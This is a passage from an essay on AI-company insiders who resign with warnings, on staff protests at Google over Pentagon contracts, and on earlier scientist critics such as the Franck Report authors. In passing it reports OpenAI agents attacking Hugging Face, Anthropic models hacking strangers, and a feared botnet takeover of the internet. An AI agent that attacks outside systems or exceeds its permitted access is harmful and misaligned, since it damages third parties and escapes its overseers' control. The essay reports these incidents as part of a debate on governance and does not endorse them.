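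In November, Coxon also said that a slide in Anthropic's presentation to investors had been a major factor in his leaving. The slide charts the fall in computing power the company needs to pretrain a model of a given quality. Coxon read the curve as showing that progress keeps speeding up. But Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026) notes that the vertical axis has no numbers, and that a footnote describes the points as internal approximations for illustration only. Omar Khattab of MIT thought the footnote meant the chart had no content, while a former Anthropic employee called it ordinary legal wording. The line also runs to October 2026, after Coxon had left, so he must have meant the trend or an earlier version. He said he wished he could give the absolute figures, but wouldn't break his confidentiality agreement.

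Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, questioned whether Coxon was in a position to know. According to Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder* (2026), Delangue said that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking the person who fixes your air conditioning about climate change. The comparison is rude but partly fair as a comment on Coxon's forecasts. It doesn't apply to his claim about what his colleagues believed, which he was well placed to report.

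Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He considered the risk from current models low, a qualification that Computertrends' *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI* (2026) includes but many retellings dropped.

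Hubinger's reply may be better evidence than the resignation. Working on this problem is his job, and he admitted publicly that he and his employer hadn't solved it. But he kept his position, and agreeing with a popular post may have carried little risk at a company whose chief executive says similar things. His 10% figure is a personal guess, not a research result, because no one has a method for measuring the chance of human extinction.

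### An old message reaches new people

Outside groups had been saying most of this for years. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. That May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Coxon's suggestion of a temporary ban was moderate by comparison.

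He added testimony about the private talk, but even that wasn't entirely new. Eight months earlier, Amodei had used a 38-page essay to warn of civilisation-level damage, as reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Other insiders had also resigned with warnings. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, a software blog (paddo, 2026), Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, against about 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and 1 million for that of Mrinank Sharma, the Anthropic researcher who left in February 2026 partly to write poetry. Leike and Sharma had both led safety teams, which Coxon had not, so their expertise gave them a stronger claim to be heard. Coxon's standing in the field therefore doesn't explain why his post drew about 28 times as many views as Leike's. View counts also don't measure how many people saw a post or how many were persuaded.

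Paddo thinks the thread spread because current employees endorsed it. That probably helped, but Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, gives more weight to earlier events. He writes that people had been warning about AI risk for years with little effect, and that by September the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs had made others more receptive. This fits the comparison with Sharma, who resigned from the same company with a similar warning five months before the attack.

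Coxon told CNN that he had revised the thread several times with a friend and wanted it to go "a bit viral", and he says he asked about ten people to share it. Daniel Kokotajlo shared it with his 50,000 followers within ten minutes. The Wall Street Journal had published an interview 18 minutes before the first post. Some defenders of the industry called this a coordinated plot to bring in regulation that would favour the biggest companies. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then asked members of the AI safety community for advice.

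Careful preparation is not evidence that he was insincere, but the network does make the selection problem worse. People who had waited years for such a resignation were ready to publicize one, and they would have done nothing for a researcher who left saying that everything was fine.

Campaigners noticed that warnings from insiders are more persuasive. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (2026) that regulation was now harder to put off because warnings were "no longer coming only from outside researchers and policymakers". He is right about the effect on an audience, but the chief executives had already signed the 2023 statement.

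### Whether he moved the executives

Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis supported him. Most of the record contradicts the Hindustan Times account of the global reckoning, which said that "it all started with a guy nobody had ever heard of".

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The same month, Amodei signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, along with his co-founder Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. The statement said that society might need the option of buying time to deal with emerging risks, and several thousand employees of rival companies signed a call for a managed slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their evaluations that summer. On 18 August OpenAI announced that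 it had also paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, described a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. Coxon himself wrote that warning shots such as Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies more feasible.

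The executives' own explanations support the same conclusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development since roughly the summer and because of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman as saying that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks". Such accounts deserve some suspicion, but these agree with documents from July and August, which nobody could have written in response to Coxon.

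Comparing the texts doesn't help his case either. Coxon and Amodei both wanted American companies to coordinate, but the July signatories had already raised the idea of slowing down. Coxon went further and suggested a temporary ban on improving models, but Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Coxon may well have affected the timing and the reception. According to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and claimed that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company and was criticising the industry as a whole. Coxon may have said so when he left, but in public he had written that neither company was acting responsibly. Chief executives don't usually go on television to explain the views of someone who worked for them for four months, so Anthropic clearly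 needed to answer the resignation. As Alberto points out in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the resignation also gave Amodei an audience already thinking about the subject.

Coxon could also have influenced executives without persuading them. At Stanford he said that the companies "only give lip service to slowing down in order to appease their employees", who might otherwise leave in large numbers. If he is right, each resignation works mainly as a threat of more. He offered no evidence for this. By then he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, and said he might have had more influence by staying to do safety research and might even go back.

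### When the seller gives the warning

Amodei's essay proposed three steps. The first was to admit the embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

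Amodei also addressed his earlier doubts about a pause. When people proposed one in 2023, he thought it made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous ones would behave. Now, he wrote, an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. This argument is respectable, and listeners can assess it without knowing his motives. But his motives matter when he describes how fast AI is improving inside Anthropic, because listeners have to take his word for it.

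Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and Alberto found readers who thought the essay was a marketing ploy ahead of the sale. Amodei mentions in the essay that people have accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, in which rules serve the regulated industry rather than the public.

The best-known accuser was David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser. In October 2025 Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay comparing AI to a real and mysterious creature. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups.

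Amodei replied a week later in a public statement. He listed the policies on which Anthropic agreed with the Trump administration and defended the company's support for California's SB 53. He pointed out that the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements, and that Anthropic would gain nothing by harming startups, which are among its most important customers.

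The reply answers the complaint about startups well, but it is weaker against the charge of capture, because a company can also gain from rules that demand what it already does. Stelling and colleagues assessed the written safety policies of 12 companies and gave Anthropic the highest score, so a law based on such policies would probably cost Anthropic less than it would cost its large rivals. But an executive can sincerely fear a technology and also profit from the rules he proposes for it. Sacks had shown only a possible motive, and he had motives of his own, as an investor and as an official who wanted fewer state laws. Reassurance can also be both sincere and profitable. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible, and Nvidia would sell fewer chips if companies trained fewer models.

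Looking at what a company gives up is more useful. Zvi collects the evidence on Anthropic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, which covers an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode. Amodei's list of Anthropic's sacrifices includes delaying a model called Mythos, refusing to sell to Chinese companies, and clashing with the US defence department. Calvin lists counterexamples. Anthropic had dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough, and had arranged to buy $500 billion of computing power. It had also told Congress, in a letter it later withdrew, that incidents in which its models hacked strangers were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration.

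Zvi accepts that Amodei's choices involved substantial sacrifices, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Either list alone would mislead because someone selected its items, and a single famous resignation misleads for the same reason. Together, the lists suggest that Anthropic makes sacrifices for some of its beliefs, but stops when they threaten its position among the leading AI developers.

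By this standard, most of the September essay required little sacrifice from Anthropic. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If so, Anthropic gave up little by asking for one, since it would keep its lead while everybody waited. The promise to admit evaluators was a greater sacrifice, because Anthropic made it alone. In November, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but by the end of that month he had delayed pretraining of a new model without waiting for his rivals to do the same. Coxon's former colleagues could point to that kind of act as sincere, though only people inside the company can tell whether the model would have been ready to train any sooner.

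## Trying to change a company from within

Two months after he left Anthropic, Jacob Coxon wondered whether he would have had more influence by staying. The standard book on that choice is *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman. Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice).

Hirschman got the idea from the Nigerian railways, which kept running badly even though lorries were taking their customers. Economists would have expected the competition to force an improvement. He argued that the customers who cared most about good service, and who would have made the most trouble, switched to lorries first. The railways kept the customers who put up with bad service, and public money covered the losses.

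An AI company can lose its critics in the same way. But staying doesn't make managers listen, because they can ignore a critic who they know will never leave. Voice works better when the critic can credibly threaten to leave, though she can use that threat only once. She has to be able to afford to go, her departure has to harm the company, and her managers have to believe she would leave.

Hirschman's example of voice without exit was the officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in Lyndon Johnson's government. He drew on an essay by James Thomson, who had been one of them. Johnson used to greet Bill Moyers, an aide who doubted the war, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Everyone knew what the dissenters would say and nobody expected them to resign, so their objections became a harmless part of meetings. Many of them stayed because they thought things would get worse without them.

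### What AI staff can bargain with

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Haydn Belfield (2020), a researcher at Cambridge, applied Hirschman's idea of voice to people who work in AI. The paper opens with a remark by Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, that the best thing AI researchers could do was "vote with their feet". Hassabis said researchers were scarce, so each of them had a lot of power. Their pay supported his claim, since some specialists with little or no industry experience were earning $300,000 to $500,000 a year.

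In April 2018, 50 researchers said they would stop collaborating with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon clarified that it wouldn't work on such weapons. The researchers were in a strong bargaining position because a boycott would have hurt the university much more than it hurt them.

Employees have more to lose. Belfield points out that few technology workers belong to a union, and that non-disclosure agreements can keep them quiet even after they leave. Many own equity they would forfeit by resigning early, as Coxon did, and OpenAI's old exit agreements put even the equity people had already earned at risk. A foreigner working in the United States on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled staff, generally has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor. Employees also have friends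 at the company, and someone who believes her employer is the most careful one in the industry has a moral reason to stay as well as a financial one.

Even so, Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16% of AI workers had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. He expected AI staff to keep much of their power unless the supply of trained people caught up with demand or a larger workforce became less united.

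### Google gives way in 2018

Google offers the best test of this, because its staff have fought the company over military work twice, eight years apart.

In March 2018 reporters revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Staff wrote an open letter asking the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build warfare technology. About 3,000 signed it in April, and IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* puts the eventual total at roughly 4,000. Several people resigned. In June Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract, and published AI Principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. In October it dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract.

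By Dür's tests this is strong evidence of influence. The timing fits, and the weapons pledge resembles the promise staff had asked for, although Google kept the right to do other work for the military. But giving up Maven cost Google little at first. The contract was reportedly worth about $15 million initially, though executives hoped it would grow. Nor did the staff stop the project. The Pentagon continued it with other contractors, including Palantir, Belfield's example of a company with little to fear from public opinion.

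They also had to start again with every new project. That August, staff learned that Google was secretly building a censored search engine for China, and wrote another open letter. Two of them complained that fighting one dubious project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

### The pledge disappears

In February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Executives had written the ban and had the power to remove it. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which justified the change by citing a global competition for leadership in AI that democracies should win.

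In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". More than 600 employees had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse, and some 20 directors and vice presidents signed it openly. Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work* quotes their claim that their "proximity to this technology" gave them a responsibility to prevent its worst uses. Their main argument was that Google couldn't find out how the military was using its models on a classified network. Google signed the contract the day they sent the letter, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

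The letter eventually had around a thousand signatures. Alphabet, Google's parent company, grew from about 85,000 employees at the time of Maven to roughly 190,000 by 2026, and the share who signed fell from about one in 20 to one in 200. Many of the later signatories worked on AI, which should have made them harder to ignore.

In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Fortune reporter Nolan (2026) looked into why staff had lost their leverage. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told the magazine that layoffs had weakened workers across the industry and that companies now hoped AI might replace engineers. She also said Google had learned from Maven how people organise, and had shut down its internal social network and many of its mailing lists. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the deal because Google had never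 clearly told them.

Belfield used five factors from labour economics to judge how much bargaining power staff have, and most of them had moved in Google's favour:

| Factor | AI staff in 2020, according to Belfield | Google staff in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The product | Helps staff, because it needs constant upkeep and consumers can turn against the company | Helps less, because Google's deal attracted little public anger |
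| Unions and contracts | Hurt staff, who have few unions and many non-disclosure agreements | Hurt more, because organising inside Google had become harder |
| The work | Helps staff, because skilled people are hard to replace | Helps a few stars, while companies hope to automate other jobs |
| The labour market | Helps staff, though more graduates are coming | Hurts many staff, after years of layoffs |
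| Willingness to act together | Fairly strong | Weaker, judging by signatures |

OpenAI's experience the same year suggests that the first factor matters a lot. Its own Pentagon deal led to dissent among staff, at least one senior resignation and a customer boycott of ChatGPT. Sam Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. It is unclear how much staff influenced his response, because customers were complaining too.

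### Alex Turner's 25 pages

*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of one employee's attempt to change the company from within. He began in January 2026, after federal agents shot dead a man named Alex Pretti in Minneapolis and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the department responsible. He doubted that a petition would work, or that Google would care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but he thought it might care about losing someone it couldn't replace.

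Turner settled on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thought Pichai would listen if Dean told him that he would have to leave. He needed someone else to make the threat because he couldn't make a credible one himself. He preferred to rely on one person because management could break up a group by offering a few members huge bonuses. The rest wouldn't know who was still willing to leave, so they would stay.

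In February the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Turner began trying to keep Google from accepting terms without those limits. He posted about it in an internal discussion channel and noted who responded with a heart. With those names and some help from friends, he collected about 250 signatures in a day or two for a petition asking Dean to act.

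In March he persuaded Dean to sign a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The New York Times then reported that Google's signatures on the brief, and the memory of Maven, had made some Pentagon officials wary of relying on the company. This is the best evidence that Turner had any influence, although the claim about the brief came from one unnamed former official. The Times report also suggests that the 2018 protest had an unplanned effect, since some Pentagon officials still remembered it eight years later.

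Turner spent his holidays writing a 25-page proposal for Google to use in the negotiations. It contained contract language that ruled out targeting without human control but allowed uses such as missile defence. A seven-seat review body, with two seats for Google's cloud business, would advise on contracts and could delay each one by at most 10 days. Executives could overrule it, but any such decision would appear in a yearly report to all AI staff. Experts in military and surveillance law read the proposal and suggested improvements. Turner also included a few demands so that Google could bargain them away.

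At lunch on 17 March, Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. On 1 April Turner messaged Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy executives evaluate the proposal. They didn't reply at first, then sent him to their staff, who liked it but said an answer would take months. Google signed within four weeks of his message to Hassabis. Turner found out late at night from a group chat, and left that summer without another job. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in October, under subpoena, he told the New York City Council that the executives never finished the evaluation.

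He had also asked for help outside Google. Stuart Russell, who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, agreed at a conference in Paris to poll members of the organisation he chairs on a statement backing Anthropic. According to Turner, the poll never took place. Russell's salary didn't depend on Google, so an employee's fears can't explain why the poll didn't happen.

### Google's side

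A Google spokesperson described the contract as an extension of an agreement from the previous November. The spokesperson said the company still agreed with the consensus that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". In a memo, Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. According to Turner, Hassabis told employees that the AI Principles hadn't really changed, because Google still asked whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. Hassabis also said the company needed to work with governments for democratic values to win out.

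Google also had commercial reasons. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk and ordered Pentagon contractors to stop using its products.

The evidence about the contract favours Turner. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told reporters that the clause on surveillance and weapons has no legal force, because it says only what the system "should not be used for". Google also gave up any right to veto lawful government decisions and agreed to help adjust its safety filters on request. These details come from press reports, since the full contract isn't public. Hassabis's claim that the principles hadn't changed is hard to accept, because they no longer name things Google would not do.

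Turner's explanation of why he failed is less convincing. He assumes Dean never threatened to resign, reasoning that a threat would have won at least one binding limit in the contract. But Dean might have made the threat and been refused. Dean left Google by early August, although Pichai tried to keep him, and has not publicly linked his departure to the Pentagon.

A few others left over the deal, but three departures over several months are not much of a threat. When Turner wrote his essay, he knew of one other, René Mayrhofer, a director in Android security. The TechRadar journalist Collins reported in June that Mayrhofer had come to see leaving as "unavoidable" (*'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, 2026). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer in London, used sick leave and holiday to stop work for a time when the deal became public. She had told Bloomberg that managers answered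 workers' concerns by asking them to trust the leadership. She resigned in October, and her reasons also included Google's contract with Israel (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026).

### A letter the bosses could sign

On 28 July 2026, three months after Google signed, employees of rival companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement that Amodei signed before he called for a slowdown. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web (*1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*),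 and Willison later counted 1,324.

The chief scientist of Meta's AI division also signed it. CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes responses from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", and Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. Neither quoted response committed the company to anything.

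In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi admires how the statement is drafted. It separates preparing to slow down from actually slowing down, avoids the word "pause" and doesn't spell out the threat of extinction, so people with quite different views could sign it. Some signers had reservations. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred planning to panicking. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take.

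Unlike the Maven letter, which asked Google to give up a contract it wanted, *Pacing the Frontier* asked employers for nothing. Several employers signed it themselves, so signing took little courage and put little pressure on management. The statement was still useful because staff at each company learned that many of their rivals' staff were worried too, which matters if everyone's excuse for racing is that the others won't stop. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave roughly this reason for signing.

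The training pauses and Amodei's essay came soon after the statement, but the attack on Hugging Face explains them at least as well as the statement does. The statement was addressed to Washington, where its effect is harder to find. White writes in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers around the world were still stuck in mid-September on how to balance safety and innovation.

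### Timnit Gebru's paper

Turner criticised Google's contracts internally for months without losing his job. Timnit Gebru, who had helped run the Gender Shades audit, lost hers at Google in December 2020 over research, and Dean, a Google executive, defended the decision.

Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. She and several co-authors, some of them outside the company, wrote a paper about the risks of large language models, including the energy needed for training, the prejudices that models absorb from text on the internet, and readers' tendency to mistake fluent text for understanding. A manager told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google didn't meet her conditions. She also emailed a group of colleagues to complain about how Google treated women and minorities, and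 told them to stop putting effort into its diversity programmes.

Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect and that her email to colleagues was inappropriate for a manager. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her. Dean said the authors submitted the paper for internal review a day before their deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He also said that the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased, and that Google had rejected an ultimatum from Gebru.

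Both accounts agree that Google wanted the paper withdrawn or its employees' names removed, and that Gebru said she might leave. She was using the threat of exit to strengthen her voice, and her managers responded by ending her employment. Whether that counts as a resignation matters in employment law, but anyone else at Google considering a similar paper would have learned the same lesson either way.

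About 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Pichai apologised for the distrust the episode had caused, and Google changed some of its procedures for reviewing research, but Gebru did not get her job back. Later that month Reuters reported that Google had added an extra review for papers on sensitive topics, and that a manager had told researchers to "strike a positive tone" in one paper. So readers can't infer much from the absence of bad news in a company's published research on its own products.

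### Money and selection

Many academics take money from the companies without working for them. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of those whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies, as had 58% of those who worked on the ethics of AI. Abdalla and Abdalla compared this with the tobacco industry's funding of research on smoking.

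They counted companies such as IBM and Nvidia as well as Google and Facebook, which makes the share larger. They also didn't show that the money changed anyone's conclusions. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero did find a strong link between industry ties and conclusions in tobacco research. In 1998 they examined 106 review articles on passive smoking and found that 94% of those by authors with ties to the industry concluded it was harmless, compared with 13% of the others. Nobody seems to have done an equivalent study of AI ethics. It would be harder to do because people can't agree on the right answers there as they can on whether smoke is harmful. Funding may also affect which questions professors ask more than how they answer them, which a comparison of conclusions would miss.

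Companies also shape criticism by choosing whom they employ. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that organisations grow more uniform over time, because people apply to places that suit them, managers hire people who fit in, and those who don't fit leave. A researcher who thinks nobody should build superintelligence is unlikely to apply to a company that is trying to build it. Those who do join may disagree fiercely about how to build it safely but still assume that somebody must. Each protest resignation removes another dissenter. If a poll finds that most employees support the company's strategy, the result partly reflects who joined and who stayed.

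### The harms that never happened

People who stay can reasonably reply that the public mostly hears about internal objections when they have failed and someone has quit. If a researcher talks her manager out of a bad contract, reporters have no contract to write about, and she may have to keep the conversation secret. Turner wrote an essay because he lost. An employee who had quietly stopped the deal would probably still be at Google and would not have spoken about it publicly.

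Hassabis holds a version of this view. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised that the military would never use its AI. Hassabis later tried to give the laboratory a semi-independent board, and after Pichai refused, he decided that personal trust and a say in the company's decisions mattered more. He said a board probably wouldn't do the right thing in a crisis. Turner answers that an insider faces the same crisis with worse incentives, including equity, friendships and a self-image tied to the company. He also asks what Hassabis's say in decisions has achieved, given that Google's terms with the Pentagon were weaker than OpenAI's.

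That is a fair question, but one contract can't settle it. Turner himself reports that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently because of an ethics review, which suggests that somebody inside could still say no. But people who achieve nothing can make the same argument for staying, as Johnson's officials did.

The best evidence for telling them apart would be a dated objection, written before a decision, followed by a change that the decision-maker attributes to it. A company could also publish the number of contracts its ethics review has refused, or let an outside evaluator read the file. Researchers could compare a team's decisions before and after its main dissenter left. The yearly report in Turner's proposal would have recorded the occasions when executives overruled their advisers, which would have shown staff whether the advice had any effect. Some small-scale records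 already exist. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, for example, tracked what their startup did about three of the legal requirements its developers had discussed. Frontier developers have published little evidence of this sort, so outsiders mostly have to take it on trust when someone says that staying has prevented a disaster.

### Who gets heard after leaving

Some critics who never joined a technology company resent the attention that others get for leaving one. *The Prodigal Techbro*, a 2020 essay by the Irish writer Maria Farrell, describes a man who gets rich at a technology company, discovers that it does harm, and becomes an authority on how to fix it. Unlike the prodigal son in the Bible, who comes home penniless and ashamed, he keeps his money and contacts, and conference organisers invite him instead of the campaigners who were right years earlier and earned very little for it. Farrell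 thought this also rewarded the wrong behaviour, since someone could get rich from the harm and later get credit for repenting. She didn't want to turn the converts away, but wanted them to learn from the people who had already done the work and to share their platforms with them.

Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google fits her argument in part. Hinton, one of the most eminent researchers in AI, resigned in 2023 to warn about its dangers, and his warning made news around the world. In a CNN interview that May, he dismissed Gebru's concerns as less serious than the possibility that AI would take over. Gebru had lost her job at Google over those concerns while Hinton was working there.

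Farrell's description fits some of the later resignations less well. Turner left without a job, and Liguori did not get rich routing electricity through power grids. A former insider may also know something that earlier critics could only suspect. And people who were right about privacy in 2010 aren't necessarily right about superintelligence.

Insiders crowd out other critics only if attention is limited. A hearing has a limited number of seats, and the critics in Gioino's report on the New York hearing, Coxon, Kokotajlo and Turner, had all left AI companies. But a famous resignation might also prompt reporters to seek out people who had been saying the same thing for years. Researchers could test this by comparing how often the press quoted these longtime critics in the months before and after Coxon's posts.

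## Scientists as critics of their own fields: the atomic bomb, missile defence and recombinant DNA

Long before anyone resigned from an AI company, physicists, computer scientists and biologists warned governments and the public about work in their own fields. These disputes are decades old, so it is easier to tell which warnings were right and which changed anything, and often these were different warnings. In 1945 a group of physicists forecast the nuclear arms race quite accurately but failed to stop the bombing of Hiroshima. In 1974 biologists persuaded laboratories around the world to postpone certain experiments because of dangers that now look much smaller than they feared.

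### The Franck Report

The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, had one of its main laboratories in Chicago. By June 1945 Germany had surrendered and most of the Chicago work was finished, so the scientists there had time to argue about what the army would do with the bomb. On 2 June Arthur Compton, who oversaw the laboratory, briefed the staff on the Interim Committee, which advised the government on nuclear policy. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes a "flurry of activity" after the briefing. Within days a committee of seven scientists, chaired by the Nobel laureate James Franck, had written a secret report.

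In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) asked the government to think hard before using the bomb on Japan without warning. They suggested first demonstrating it in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. If countries could agree to control nuclear weapons, they argued, a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an agreement. If countries couldn't agree, an arms race would start as soon as the United States revealed that the bomb worked, so the country should keep quiet and build up its lead. The case for waiting therefore didn't depend on mercy for Japanese civilians or optimism about the Soviet Union.

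The Franck Report estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the army, had predicted that it would take up to 20 years.

The Chicago scientists' predictions about the bomb itself were less accurate. They thought a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT might exist in ten years, and doubted that the first bombs would be powerful enough to make Japan surrender. The bomb that exploded over Nagasaki less than two months later had about that power. Engineers and physicists at Los Alamos, in New Mexico, had designed it, and the army discouraged laboratories from sharing what they knew, so the Chicago scientists, who worked on another part of the project, knew little about the design.

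Franck and his colleagues disclaimed authority on national policy but wrote that they had a duty to speak, because they belonged to a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger while the rest of mankind didn't. Compton, Ernest Lawrence, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi made a similar disclaimer in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* but reached the opposite conclusion. They could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Because eminent physicists disagreed, the government could follow the ones who shared its view.

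The Chicago scientists disagreed among themselves too. In July Compton had a colleague poll 150 of them. The largest group, 46%, wanted a military demonstration in Japan and then a new chance for the Japanese to surrender. Another 26% preferred a demonstration in the United States with Japanese witnesses, and 15% would have let the military use the bomb in whatever way would end the war fastest.

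Leo Szilard, who sat on Franck's committee, also wrote a petition to President Truman. The first version asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in that phase of the war, and 59 people signed it, according to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*. Szilard softened it to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the Allies had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. It had 70 signatures, including Szilard's.

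Mitchell writes in *The First Nuclear Protest* that the FBI was already following Szilard, and that Groves asked Churchill's science adviser how to combat him. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, where Groves held it until 1 August, and Truman apparently never saw it. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, found two later lists in the same government file. They sort the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important", often with the date they left the project. Dannen concludes that officials probably used the lists to retaliate.

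Outsiders couldn't contribute because they didn't know the bomb existed, and anyone who told them would have broken the Espionage Act. Nobody can say whether a demonstration of the bomb would have ended the war, but the scientists who proposed one never got to make their case to the president, who could have ordered it.

### Civilian control and the hydrogen bomb

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public, and many people wanted to listen. In October 1945 the War Department backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have let serving military officers run a new atomic energy agency and set heavy penalties for breaking its secrecy rules. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence endorsed the bill, but many younger scientists did not. They formed local associations that soon merged as the Federation of American Scientists.

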